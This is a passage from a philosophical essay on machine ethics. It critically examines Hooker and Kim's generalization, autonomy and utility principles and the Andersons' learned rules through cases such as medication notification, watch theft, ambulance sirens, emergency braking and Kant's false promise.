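1. Ethicists agree that the machine should not notify the overseer.
2. Therefore the machine ought not to notify the overseer.

The step is invalid without a further premise, such as that machines ought to do what ethicists agree on. Kim and colleagues consider a similar premise, that machines ought to have our values no matter what. They accept that it makes the argument valid, but ask what facts could justify it. They argue that learning the answer from more verdicts would be circular, because designers need independent principles to decide which verdicts are fit for training.

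The Andersons defend the extra premise on the grounds that ethicists are experts, whereas Tay's designers had no comparable reason to trust Twitter users. People defer to experts in other fields without committing a fallacy. A patient who takes a medicine because doctors agree that it works, for example, is relying on a premise about doctors' reliability. But outsiders can check doctors' judgements against recovery rates, while they can check ethicists' judgements only against other moral judgements. The charge that the Andersons derive "ought" from "is" seems too strong, because they rely on a normative premise. The dispute is about whether ethicists deserve to be trusted in this way.

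### The price of autonomy

Hooker and Kim's remaining objection is that the score for violating someone's autonomy has to grow with the number of people who benefit. They imagine a company whose manager is unjustly accused of fraud. By testifying falsely, the company could send the manager to prison, satisfy the media and raise its share price. If each of 10,000 stockholders gains one unit of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the total. With a single stockholder, −2 would be enough, as in the medication case. Yet the company does the same thing to the manager either way, and it is hard to see why the wrong should be five thousand times as great because more people profit.

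This is a serious problem for any system that adds up benefits and weighs the total against autonomy. The Andersons' learned rule for health-care workers instead sets a minimum value for autonomy and rules out any option below it, however much good that option would do. It never permits a challenge to a fully autonomous decision. A similar rule for companies could protect the manager at −2, no matter how many stockholders there were.

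However, the program sets its minimums to fit the training verdicts, so they protect the manager only if ethicists have already judged such sacrifices wrong and the scoring puts this case in the same class as the cases they judged. Someone must also decide, before any learning starts, that framing an innocent person and notifying an overseer about a missed dose both score −2 for autonomy. Hooker and Kim conclude that the system lacks an adequate notion of autonomy. In their own treatment of the medication case, they drop the scores and ask whether notifying the overseer would interfere with the patient's plans.

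## The generalization test for a machine's rules

Hooker and Kim want ethical rules that don't depend on an overseer's choice of code or on ethicists' verdicts about cases, so they start from what it means to act for a reason. From this they derive the generalization principle, which rules out a plan if the agent's reasons for it would no longer hold once everyone with those reasons acted the same way. The idea comes from Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. The principle rules out theft and convenient lies, but it also seems to rule out harmless plans, such as playing tennis at an hour when the courts are empty.

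### From reasons to a rule for everyone

The derivation begins with the difference between action and mere behaviour. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) illustrate it with hiccups. A hiccup has physical causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups also has physical causes, but it can be explained by reasons too, since hiccups are annoying and people say that holding one's breath helps. Behaviour that can also be explained by reasons is action. The reasons may be bad, as long as they are coherent enough to explain the choice.

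Since actions rest on reasons, a decision to act has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Hooker and Kim call such a rule an action plan. The reasons must be jointly sufficient, meaning that the agent has decided to act whenever they all apply. Each must also be necessary, meaning that the agent might not act without it. The form suits machines because programmers already write instructions as if-then rules. In the 2018 paper, however, the agent is the programmer, and the question is whether the programmer can ethically put the rule into the machine.

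The next step is the universality of reason: whether reasons justify an act does not depend on who has them. An agent who takes certain reasons to justify an act must take them to justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Hooker and Kim infer that choosing an act for oneself amounts to choosing it for everyone with the same reasons. This gives them the generalization principle: the agent must be rational in believing that the reasons for the act are consistent with the assumption that everyone with those reasons acts the same way. Their first example is a person who lies whenever it is convenient to deceive someone:

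1. The agent lies when deception is convenient (the plan).
2. The agent thereby adopts this as a policy for everyone (universality of reason).
3. If everyone lied when deception was convenient, nobody would believe the lies (a belief the agent cannot rationally avoid).
4. Then nobody would be deceived, and the reasons for lying would no longer justify it (from 3).
5. The agent's reasons conflict with the policy the agent has adopted (from 2 and 4).

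The argument depends only on whether the liar's reasons are consistent with everyone acting on them, not on whether other people will start lying.

Line 2 needs more than the universality of reason. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”*, finds a similar gap in Kant, who first requires that conditions justifying an act for one agent justify it for any agent in those conditions, and then replaces this with a different requirement. A rule about lying can meet the first requirement but not the second. Someone could hold that anyone may lie when lying is convenient and would work. If everyone lied, lying would seldom work, so people would seldom have those reasons, but the view still treats everyone alike and contains no contradiction. To reach the generalization principle, Hooker and Kim need the further premise that a justification must still hold when everyone acts on it at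 once. That premise is attractive, but consistency alone does not require it.

### The formula

Hooker and Kim call a plan generalizable if it satisfies the generalization principle. In their notation, when agent a adopts a plan with reasons C and action A, the plan can pass only if the following formula is true:

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- C(a) means that all the reasons apply to a, and A(a) means that a does the act.
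- C(x) ⇒ A(x) means that agent x takes the reasons as justifying the act. The double arrow is neither the ordinary "if p then q" nor logical entailment.
- ∀x means "for every agent x".
- P(S) means that it is physically possible for S to be true. It has nothing to do with the P for permission in deontic logic.
- □S means that the agent is rationally required to believe S, so that denying S would be irrational. ◇S is short for ¬□¬S and means that the agent can rationally believe S.

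The whole formula therefore means that the agent can rationally believe it is physically possible for everyone to adopt the plan while the agent's reasons still hold and the agent acts on them. The box represents belief, not obligation, and the formula has no symbol for "ought". The moral verdict comes from the principle that a plan must pass the test.

The formula must include C(a) and A(a). Without them, the liar could cite a world where everyone has the policy of convenient lying but nobody has an opportunity to use it. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, reads Kant's test in a similar way. The agent must be able to will a maxim (Kant's term for the principle an agent acts on) as their own and at the same time will that it become a universal law. Kleingeld locates the contradiction between two acts of will, whereas Hooker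 and Kim ask only what the agent can rationally believe.

The 2018 formula states a necessary condition, so a programmer can rule a plan out if the formula is false but can't conclude that the plan is generalizable if it is true. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), an early version of the paper with Donaldson, has "if and only if" in place of "only if", and Kim and colleagues kept the change in 2021. With this wording, a true formula proves that the plan is generalizable. The plan may still be unethical, since Kim and colleagues have separate tests for utility and autonomy.

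*Case Study* (2020), which applies the principle to language technology, uses a stronger version, in which an action is ethical if and only if a world where everyone does it for the same reasons is conceivable. This version permits too much. Pomona College's *Discussion of Kant's Cases* (2023), a set of course notes on a commentary by Henry Allison, raises the case of beating someone up out of anger. A world where every angry person does this is unpleasant but conceivable.

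Kim and colleagues say that they only borrow logical notation and do not define a deductive system or a formal semantics. A theorem prover therefore cannot use the formula to check whether a plan passes, although *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) does propose a logic for Kant's universal law. Kim and colleagues also do not define the double arrow precisely. They take the formula to mean that everyone steals when the reasons apply, but this does not follow if the arrow means only that people regard certain reasons as justifying theft. The inference requires Hooker and Kim's earlier point that an agent who takes reasons as sufficient has decided to act on them.

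### The stolen watch

A customer in a department store sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras, and steals one. Hooker and Kim give the plan two reasons:

- C₁: the agent would like a new watch.
- C₂: the agent can get away with stealing one.
- A₁: the agent steals the watch.

Putting these into the formula gives the plan's test proposition, the statement that must be true for the plan to pass:

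◇P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) ∧ ∀x( C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ A₁(x) ) )

Hooker and Kim judge it false. Many customers would like a new watch and could take one just as easily. If they all did, the shop would put its watches under glass and install a security system, and the thief could no longer get away with it. C₁ would still hold, because the thief would still want a watch, but C₂ would not, and that is enough for the plan to fail the test.

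How shops would react is a matter of fact, and Kim and colleagues suggest collecting responses from shop owners. The argument against the theft is then:

1. The plan is ethical only if its test proposition is true (the generalization principle).
2. The test proposition is false (evidence from shop owners).
3. The plan is unethical (from 1 and 2).

The argument is valid, and it does not derive "ought" from "is", because line 1 is a normative premise. The shop owners only have to know what they would do about theft, and they need no opinion on whether it is wrong.

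However, they cannot settle how strictly to read P. It is physically possible for everyone to adopt the thief's plan while one careless shop leaves its watches out, and a rational agent can believe this. On this literal reading, the test proposition is true and the theft passes. Kim and colleagues use the same reading in an example about braking, where a possibility satisfies the same operators "even if this is improbable". But their verdict on the watch depends on the stricter question of whether the thief would still get away with it if everyone stole. The printed formula requires only that this could happen, so the principle as stated in words is stronger than the formula, and Hooker and Kim's verdicts depend on the stronger version.

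### The ambulance and the wording of reasons

An agent can also try to pass the test by describing its reasons very narrowly. In Hooker and Kim's example, an ambulance driver with no medical emergency uses the siren and lights to get through heavy traffic. The driver's stated reasons are being late for an appointment with the boss, needing the siren to get through the traffic, and being able to get away with it. This plan passes because the situation is so rare that the driver could still get away with it if every ambulance driver did the same.

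Hooker and Kim reply that these are probably not the driver's real reasons. Suppose the driver was running late to collect children from day care because the engine had been slow to start. If the driver would use the siren then too, the boss is not part of the reason for using it. The real reasons would then be that it is important to be on time, that the driver will be late without the siren, and that the driver can get away with using it. If all ambulance drivers acted on those reasons, the city would monitor them and crack down, so the real plan fails the generalization test.

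Hooker and Kim therefore require an action plan to be maximal, meaning as general as possible while still accurately describing the agent's reasoning. They state the requirement formally:

If C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

Here C′ is the narrower set of reasons. If the boss's appointments are important, being late for the boss implies being late for something important, but not the reverse. Once the broad rule counts as the driver's plan, the narrow rule no longer counts as one, so the driver cannot submit it for testing. The requirement gives no way to find out which broad rule the driver actually has.

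Allison has a simpler answer to very specific maxims, such as a plan to make a false promise to a particular person on a particular date. According to the notes from Pomona College, Allison thinks nobody really has maxims like that. One student on the course objected that people often excuse bad behaviour as "just this once". Allison's answer is harder to defend for software, because a program can contain rules as specific as its designer likes.

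Hooker and Kim (2019) give the example of a self-driving ambulance with a separate rule for each pair of locations and each time of day. Under one rule, it uses the siren between 9 and 10 am to carry a non-emergency patient from X to Y by route Z, if the siren saves time. Each rule applies so rarely that other drivers would not change their behaviour even if every ambulance followed it. Together, though, the rules amount to a policy of using the siren to save time on any trip. Hooker and Kim test the general plan from which the designer derived these rules. If every ambulance followed that plan, other drivers would ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time.

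The last step is again a question of fact. Kim and colleagues propose finding out whether most drivers would ignore sirens if ambulances abused them in this way. Such a survey cannot establish that saving time was the designer's real reason. That reason is obvious in this example, but Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify maximal plans.

### The lie that protected Anne Frank

The principle does not forbid all lying, though Kant notoriously condemned a lie told to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a friend. Slate Star Codex's *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (2014) describes a version in which the liar sends the murderer to the next town and calls the police while he is away.

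Hooker and Kim conclude that a lie told in a real case passes the test. Employees in an Amsterdam office building told the Nazi state police that they had no idea where Anne Frank and her family were, although the family was hiding in the building. They lied to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with this reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but the lies would still not tip them off. A lie of convenience fails the test because it works only if someone believes it.

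The verdict depends on how one states the employees' reasons. They presumably also hoped that the police would believe them and leave. If that hope is one of their reasons, the plan fails the test, because the police would not believe such answers if everyone in this position lied. Hooker and Kim could reply that the hope was not a necessary reason, since telling the truth would have been so much worse that the employees would have lied even if they expected the police to doubt them. By the same reasoning, the lie to the murderer might also pass the test.

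It would also permit a burglar to lie to the police that he has no idea where the stolen goods are. The burglar also wants to avoid tipping off the police, and would still succeed if every burglar lied. The generalization test cannot distinguish this lie from the one in Amsterdam, so the objection to the burglar's lie has to come from another principle.

### Tennis when the courts are empty

The burglar's lie passes when it seems that it should fail. Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, discusses a well-known example of the opposite error, due to T. M. Scanlon. Someone plays tennis on Sunday morning to avoid waiting for a court. One reason is that the player wants to play without waiting, and the other is that playing on Sunday morning avoids a wait. If everyone who wanted to play without waiting came on Sunday morning, the courts would be full and the second reason would no longer hold.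 The plan fails in the same way as the theft and the misuse of the siren:

| Plan | Reason that would no longer hold | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a watch from an open case | The thief can get away with it | Shops would lock up their watches |
| Use a siren to save time | The siren saves time | Drivers would ignore sirens |
| Play on Sunday morning | The player avoids waiting | The courts would be full |

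Yet the tennis player has done nothing wrong. The 2018 "only if" does not help, because both versions make a plan with a false test proposition unethical. Wieland also cites Barbara Herman's examples of driving to school by a route that others avoid and going to the cinema at six because the crowds come at eight. Many sensible rules for machines have the same form. A navigation system may choose a street because it is quiet, and an electric car may charge at night because demand is low. An engineer could not use a test that rejected all of these rules.

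One reply uses the requirement of maximality. The player does not care whether it is Sunday, and would play on Saturday if the courts were empty then. Michael Cholbi therefore restates the plan as playing when the courts are available and the player's schedule permits. Everyone can adopt this plan, and the player can still find a free court. The test then correctly permits the player's tennis, once Sunday is removed from the plan as the boss was removed from the ambulance driver's.

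The same method can let bad plans pass the test. Cholbi includes a detail in a plan if changing it would lead the agent to act differently. Wieland applies this to someone who takes a slave to avoid working. That person would presumably not do so if others would enslave them in turn, so the plan must include the condition that others will not enslave them. The plan passes with that condition included.

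The watch example has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real thief may have further reasons, such as not expecting to feel guilty. If the thief would not steal without that reason, the reason belongs in the plan, and the test then covers only people who could steal without guilt. There may be so few of these people that shops would still leave their watches on open display, and the theft would then pass the test.

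Two other replies do not solve the problem. McCarty, in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative*, describes the act as playing tennis or waiting one's turn, which everyone can do at once. But Wieland points out that the player wanted to avoid waiting and still could not avoid it. Other Kantians would test a broader maxim, such as looking after one's physical well-being. Wieland objects that without a criterion for when to generalize, a slaveholder could redescribe a plan just as broadly.

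Thomas Pogge's version of the test is to imagine that everyone feels morally free to act on the plan, and that those inclined to do so act on it. Most people would still prefer to spend Sunday morning in bed or at church, so the courts stay empty and the tennis plan passes. Without moral scruples, however, many people might steal watches or take slaves, so those plans fail. This version gives the right answers and also deals with the thief who feels no guilt. But it makes the factual question much harder, because shop owners can report how they would react to widespread theft but not how many people would steal if nobody thought it wrong.

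Wieland's own solution makes the plan depend on what other people prefer. A player then passes the test by planning to come on Sunday morning unless too many others also want to play. Wieland contrasts this player with one of a thousand fishers who have agreed to clean a polluted lake. The fisher plans not to clean, reasoning that one person's share makes no difference, and would stick to this even if the others also preferred not to clean. If everyone did this, the lake would stay polluted and the fisher would lose their livelihood, so the plan fails the test.

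An engineer could build Wieland's condition into a machine, for example by having a booking system check demand before it takes a slot. But a player who comes on Sunday morning regardless of what others want then fails the test, even if the courts are empty. Wieland accepts this result and describes the fault as indifference towards other people, which is a moral criticism rather than a contradiction in the player's reasons. Someone must also decide which preferences count. Wieland discusses a husband who leaves all the housework to his wife, who prefers this only because she is oppressed, and argues that he should find out what she really prefers.

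Pogge's and Wieland's replies both separate the tennis player from the thief, but only by adding to the formula. Allen Wood doubts that any version of the test can separate them on its own, because a plausible objection to free riding presupposes a duty that everyone is supposed to follow. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, argues against rule consequentialists and contractualists that the title question expresses only one objection, that the agent is making an unfair exception of themselves, and is not the fundamental moral test.

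That more modest role suits Hooker and Kim's formula too. When a rule fails the test, the engineer learns that it works only as long as other people don't act on it, and must then ask whether relying on them is unfair. The formula doesn't represent the difference between the thief, who relies partly on customers who leave the watches alone because stealing is wrong, and the tennis player, who relies on people who prefer to sleep.

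## The tests for interference with others and for utility

The generalization test allows some harmful plans, such as the burglar's lie to the police, and Hooker and Kim never meant it to work alone. They add two principles. The autonomy principle makes a plan wrong if the agent must rationally believe that it interferes with another agent's ethical plan. The utility principle requires the agent to choose the most beneficial act that passes the other tests.

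Murder, enslavement and serious injury are the plainest violations of autonomy, because they stop the victim from carrying out almost any plan. Kim and colleagues derive the principle from the universality of reason:

1. An agent interferes with someone's plan for certain reasons.
2. That person could have the same reasons to interfere with the agent's plan.
3. The agent must accept that the reasons would justify that interference too (universality of reason).
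4. The agent therefore decides to act and also endorses being stopped, which is a contradiction.

Line 4 needs more support. A runner who plans to win a race can accept that the other runners have equally good reasons to win, without deciding to lose. The 2018 paper argues instead that a rational set of rules for everyone can't contain rules that interfere with each other. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the runners also follow rules they all accept.

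### When two plans are inconsistent

Suppose that agent a has the plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) and agent b has the plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b). In the 2021 paper, the two plans are consistent when this condition holds:

◇P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ¬□P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

The operators have the same meanings as in the generalization formula. The plans are consistent if a can rationally believe that both acts can happen, or can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons cannot both apply. The second condition is enough because a plan calls for its act only when its reasons apply, so plans whose reasons never apply together never call for both acts at once.

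The 2018 formula is more complicated because it tests a plan against the plans of a whole group. Agent a violates the joint autonomy of agents 1 to n when:

□P( C(a) ∧ C₁(a₁) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(aₙ) ) ∧ □( A(a) ↪ ¬( A₁(a₁) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(aₙ) ) )

The hooked arrow means that a's act interferes with the others' acts, so that the others cannot all carry out theirs. Hooker and Kim do not analyse interference. With a single other agent b, negating the 2021 condition gives □¬P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∧ □P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) ). The part about reasons is the same as in 2018, but the 2021 version replaces the hooked arrow with the statement that the two acts cannot both happen, and it compares plans in pairs.

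Both simplifications lose something. Hooker and Kim made the arrow run one way because they did not want to say that someone who crosses a street interferes with a person trying to pull them off it. "Cannot both happen" runs both ways, so the 2021 condition does not show who is interfering with whom. Comparing plans in pairs also misses a case that Kim and colleagues raise in a footnote, in which someone throws a bomb into a crowd. The thrower can rationally believe of each person that this one might escape, so every pair of plans passes. But the thrower cannot rationally believe that everyone will escape, so the plans fail the joint version, which tests them all together.

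### The pedestrian at the bus stop

A pedestrian wants to reach a bus stop across the street and has decided to cross if no car is coming. Let w be "the pedestrian wants to reach the stop", c "a dangerous car is approaching", x "the pedestrian crosses now" and y "the robot pulls the pedestrian off the street". The pedestrian's plan is w ∧ ¬c ⇒ x. A robot companion then grabs the pedestrian in one of two situations:

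| | No car is coming | A car is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | w ∧ ¬c ∧ x ⇒ y | c ∧ x ⇒ y |
| Can both acts happen? | No | No |
| Can both sets of reasons apply? | Yes | No, because one contains c and the other ¬c |
| Result | Violation | No violation |

The robot uses the same force in both situations. But the pedestrian planned to cross only if the road was clear, so with a car coming, the pedestrian has no plan to cross, even while stepping into the road. The principle protects the plan, and stepping into the road when a car is coming departs from it.

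This is an attractive account of a rescue, and a scoring system that gave every act of coercion the same negative score would not capture it. But whether the rescue respects autonomy depends on the pedestrian's plan. A pedestrian who enjoys dodging traffic may have the plan w ⇒ x, with no condition about cars. The two sets of reasons can then apply together, and the rescue violates autonomy. The robot cannot tell which plan a stranger has, but the principle forbids an act only if the agent is rationally required to believe that it interferes. A robot that reasonably believes the pedestrian is an ordinary one may therefore carry out the rescue.

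### Consent, and plans that do not count

Informed consent works through the same if-part. In Hooker and Kim's example, a patient who plans to travel next month signs a form that mentions possible complications, then has an operation. By signing, the patient changes the travel plan to "if the surgery causes no complications, travel next month". If complications keep the patient at home, the robot surgeon has not interfered with that plan. Hooker and Kim add that giving consent must itself be a coherent action plan.

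Hooker and Kim hold that a plan which fails an ethical test lacks a coherent set of reasons and so is not, strictly speaking, an action plan. A robot that grabs its owner's arm to stop the owner from stealing a phone therefore does not violate the owner's autonomy. Coercion is exempt only if it prevents nothing but unethical behaviour. A robot that locks its owner in a closet to stop tax evasion violates autonomy because it also prevents the owner from doing many ethical things.

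Because of this exemption, errors in the generalization test carry over into the autonomy test. The person who plays tennis on Sunday morning because the courts are empty fails the generalization test as printed. The player then has no action plan for anyone to respect, so a robot could bar the gate to the court without violating autonomy. Hooker and Kim note that such interference may still be unethical for other reasons, but the autonomy principle would not forbid it.

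### The medication policy

Hooker and Kim apply all three principles to the Andersons' case of the patient who refuses a medicine. The Andersons scored notifying the overseer as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only the two ethicists' expert opinion. On their own account, notification alone does not interfere with any action plan. The patient may not want the overseer to know, but a preference is not an action plan. The patient may also plan not to tell the overseer personally, but the machine's message does not interfere with that plan.

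The argument for notifying then runs as follows:

1. Neither option violates the generalization principle (assumption).
2. Notifying interferes with none of the patient's plans.
3. Notifying produces more expected utility than not notifying (assumption).
4. An agent must choose the available act with the most expected utility among those that pass the other two tests (the utility principle).
5. The machine ought to notify the overseer (from 1 to 4).

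This reverses the ethicists' verdict. The result depends heavily on line 3, which Hooker and Kim support only by saying that taking the medicine on time does some good. But notifying someone does not itself make the patient take the medicine, and a patient who learns that the machine reports refusals may start hiding them. If those drawbacks outweigh a little comfort, the utility principle gives the ethicists' answer. Line 2 also depends on how the patient is described. Someone who has decided to manage their own treatment without the staff's involvement has a plan rather than just a wish, and notification might well interfere with it.

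Hooker and Kim then change the case so that notification has a cost. Patients who miss a dose now lose certain privileges, and some patients plan to use them. Let n be "the patient has given informed consent to notification", m "the patient takes the medicine on time" and p "the patient wants to use the privileges". The acts are N, the machine notifies the overseer, and U, the patient uses the privileges. The proposed policy is to notify only with consent:

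n ∧ ¬m ⇒ N

Hooker and Kim attribute two plans to patients who know about the policy:

- m ∧ p ⇒ U, for a patient who has taken the medicine.
- ¬n ∧ ¬m ∧ p ⇒ U, for a patient who has refused it and never consented to notification.

Notification prevents a patient from using the privileges, so N and U conflict. The policy therefore respects autonomy only if its reasons and the patient's cannot both apply. For the first plan, the combined reasons are n ∧ ¬m ∧ m ∧ p, which contains both m and ¬m. For the second, they are n ∧ ¬m ∧ ¬n ∧ p, which contains both n and ¬n. Both combinations are contradictions, so the policy interferes with neither plan. A policy of notifying without consent, ¬m ⇒ N, interferes with the second plan because ¬m ∧ ¬n ∧ p is possible.

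The logic is correct, but setting out the cases shows how little it had to prove:

| | Patient has consented | Patient has not consented |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | First plan applies | First plan applies |
| Refused the medicine | Machine notifies | Second plan applies |

The machine acts in only one of the four cases, the one for which Hooker and Kim give the patient no plan. A patient might well consent on arrival, refuse a dose months later and still intend to use the privileges. That plan, n ∧ ¬m ∧ p ⇒ U, would conflict with the policy. Hooker and Kim exclude it by assuming that a rational plan to use the privileges after a refusal must include the condition ¬n. The assumption is reasonable if n means consent that still stands, because a patient who withdraws consent then falls under the second plan. It is harder to accept if n means a form signed at admission, as in Hooker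 and Kim's 2019 version of the rule. In that version, the medicine prevents disorientation, the staff confine disoriented patients to the building, and the machine reports a refusal if the patient agreed to such reports when they voluntarily entered the home.

The assumption has another problem. Consenting patients must include ¬n in their plans because they know they would otherwise lose the privileges. But suppose the home announces that it will report every refusal, whether or not anyone consents. Patients now know they will lose the privileges whenever they refuse a dose, so by the same reasoning no rational patient plans to use them after a refusal. This rules out the second plan, so the policy interferes with nobody even without consent. To avoid this result, Hooker and Kim need a reason why consent may change a patient's plans but an announcement may not.

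Reasons of that kind exist outside the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists trust, self-ownership and non-domination (freedom from other people's arbitrary power) among the main grounds for requiring consent. An announcement gives the patient none of these. Hooker and Kim come close to this point when they say staff should talk the policy through with patients instead of handing them a sheaf of papers, and that patients need realistic alternatives to consenting. The letter n stands for all of this, and someone has to judge whether n is true of a patient who had nowhere else to go.

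### Braking, and what counts as possible

In the 2021 paper, a pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows closely behind. The driver, or the software's designer if the car drives itself, can brake hard or not. The pedestrian and the driver behind both have plans that a serious injury would prevent.

Kim and colleagues check each option against the consistency condition. For both options, the reasons can apply together, so the result depends on whether the acts can also occur together. Braking passes because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time, "even if this is improbable". Not braking fails because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will be able to carry on as planned. Only braking passes, so the driver must brake, and Kim and colleagues see no need to consult the other two principles.

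*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* stipulates that failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Pedestrians do sometimes leap clear, however, so it is worth varying the odds while keeping the same reading of "possible":

| Chance that the pedestrian escapes if the driver does not brake | Chance of a safe stop if the driver brakes | Braking | Not braking |
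|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | passes | fails |
| 1% | 1% | passes | passes |
| 1% | 0% | fails | passes |
| 0% | 0% | fails | fails |

Suppose the vehicle behind is a bus with forty passengers. In the top row, the driver must brake even though a crash is 99% likely, because the utility principle is not applied. If the pedestrian's chance of escape rises to 1%, both options pass the autonomy test and the choice depends on the utility principle, which will probably favour not braking, to spare the passengers. That one-point rise would reverse the verdict, whereas raising the chance of a safe stop from 1% to 99% would not change the autonomy test's result for braking.

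A designer could avoid this by ignoring very small chances. If the software treats anything below 5% as impossible, a 1% chance of a safe stop is no longer enough for the braking plan to pass, and both options in the top row fail. If the cut-off is 0.5%, braking passes again. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* holds that the physics of the situation decides these tests, so there is little point in asking drivers for their opinions. Physics can determine the odds, but the designer would still have to choose the cut-off.

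The worked examples don't settle where it should be either. Braking passes under the lenient reading, but so does the watch theft. The strict reading rules out the theft, but it also rules out braking whenever a safe stop is improbable.

### The utility principle

Utilitarians usually judge an act by its consequences, but Hooker and Kim's version judges the agent's choice by what the agent can rationally believe about them. A sensible decision is therefore not wrong just because it turns out badly. They argue, roughly, that an agent who pursues means must value something as an end, such as happiness, and that the universality of reason requires the agent to regard that end as valuable for everyone. A utilitarian concludes that the agent should maximize its total.

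The last step is disputable because someone who values everyone's happiness might prioritize whoever has the least. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, which they associate with John Rawls, but use the simple total as a good enough approximation for most practical purposes.

Suppose that an agent plans to do A in certain circumstances. Let u(A) be the total net expected utility of doing A there, over everyone affected. Let E(B) mean that an act B is available to the agent in the same circumstances and that the plan to do it is generalizable and respects autonomy. The plan to do A satisfies the utility principle only if:

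◇∀B( E(B) → u(A) ≥ u(B) )

In words, the agent can rationally believe that no permissible alternative would do more good.

The utility test must rank only permissible alternatives. Otherwise, the company in the earlier example, which could raise its share price by sending an innocent manager to prison, might have no ethical option. If its 10,000 stockholders gained enough from false testimony, honest testimony would fail the utility test for producing too little benefit. False testimony would fail the autonomy test, because prison prevents the manager from carrying out any number of ethical plans. Including E in the formula keeps false testimony out of the ranking, however many stockholders there are, so nobody has to assign a value to the manager's autonomy.

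The formula treats acts as predicates, that is, as things that may be true of an agent. "For every act B" therefore generalizes over predicates, which makes the formula second-order. Ordinary quantified logic, called first-order, generalizes only over individuals, such as agents or cars. The difference creates a practical problem, because no proof procedure can derive every valid formula of second-order logic in its standard interpretation. A machine with a short list of options can avoid the problem by making one comparison for each option, as in the medication case, which had only two.

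Kim and colleagues consider a driver who plans to join a busy main road from a side street without waiting for a gap. In some countries, drivers on the main road expect this and make room. In others, it is a dangerous surprise, and the plan fails because waiting has higher expected utility. A designer can find out which is the case by asking local drivers what they consider acceptable. The designer treats their opinions as facts about how they will react, so their approval of reckless merging would not by itself make it right. The answer may differ for a self-driving car, because people may expect machines to follow different norms from human drivers.

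### Whether the principles can conflict

Kim and colleagues say that they use this version of utilitarianism so that it is consistent with the other two principles. They succeed in one respect, because the utility test cannot forbid every option that the other two principles allow. If an agent has a finite list of options and at least one of them is generalizable and respects autonomy, the option with the highest expected utility among those will pass all three tests.

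The guarantee no longer holds when no option passes the other two tests. Generalization seldom causes this, because it tests an act together with its reasons. Breaking a promise for convenience fails, but breaking one because keeping it would injure somebody is a different plan, and promises would survive if everyone did it. Considering the reasons helps less with the autonomy test. When both agents' reasons actually hold, they can hold together, so the plans are consistent only if both acts can happen. In the bottom row of the braking table, the driver must either brake or not brake, and both violate autonomy. Kim and colleagues could perhaps reply that people on the road have implicitly consented to some risk of collision, but that would apply to the pedestrian as well as the driver behind.

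Another problem is that each test refers to the others. Whether a plan respects autonomy depends on whether the plans it interferes with are ethical, which in turn depends partly on utility and interference. Kim and colleagues define this recursively, which works only if the chain ends somewhere. It does not end if two self-driving cars are heading for the last parking space, each with a plan that passes the other tests. The first car's plan is ethical only if the second's is not, and vice versa. Either plan could be the ethical one under the definition, which does not determine which. Having each car plan to park only if the space is still free when it arrives does not solve this, because the consistency condition compares the plans' reasons without their acts, and the space could be free on both arrivals if the first car drove on.

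The reading of "possible" determines how often the principles leave an agent with no permissible option. If the slightest chance counts, hardly any risky act violates autonomy, so dilemmas are rare, but the principle protects people from very little. Hooker, in *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, applies the autonomy principle more strictly to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a defective petrol tank. Ford decided against a repair that would have cost $137.5 million ($11 on each of 12.5 million cars) and prevented a projected 180 deaths, after its managers calculated that the cost exceeded the benefit. Hooker objects that they applied only the utility test, and that selling the cars violated autonomy because they had to believe that some customers would die.

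Ford would pass on the reading that permits braking, because it was physically possible that nobody would die. On the stricter reading Ford fails, but every other carmaker would also fail without its customers' consent, since carmakers all know that some of their customers will be killed on the road. Hooker answers that people who ride in a sound car accept a known risk, whereas Ford's customers could not accept the risk of a defect they had never heard of.

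## Kant's universal law as a formal proof

People have to judge whether a plan passes Hooker and Kim's tests, but other researchers have tried to turn Kant's own test into one that a program can carry out. Kant stated his basic moral principle, the categorical imperative, in several ways. One is the formula of universal law, which requires people to act only on a maxim that they can also will as a law for everyone.

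Kant's best-known example is a person who needs money and promises to repay a loan without intending to. Kant argued that if everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them as "vain pretenses". Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, lists several philosophers who call this Kant's best or easiest example, so a formal version of the test should at least give the right result for it.

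### What contradicts what

Kant held that the maxim of making a false promise to borrow money contradicts itself once it becomes a law, but philosophers disagree about what the contradiction is. On the logical reading, the act is inconceivable in a world where everyone acts on the maxim. If everyone in need made false promises, the practice of promising would die out, and a false promise would become impossible. On the teleological reading, the law conflicts with purposes that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness. On the practical reading, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose. The borrower could still say the words but would not get the money.

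The logical reading has trouble condemning violence. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) discusses the case of a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this, so there is no logical contradiction. There is a contradiction on the practical reading, because the mother has to be alive to sleep, and if every mother killed this way, her own might have killed her as a baby. The teleological reading can also condemn the killing, but only with an account of people's natural purposes.

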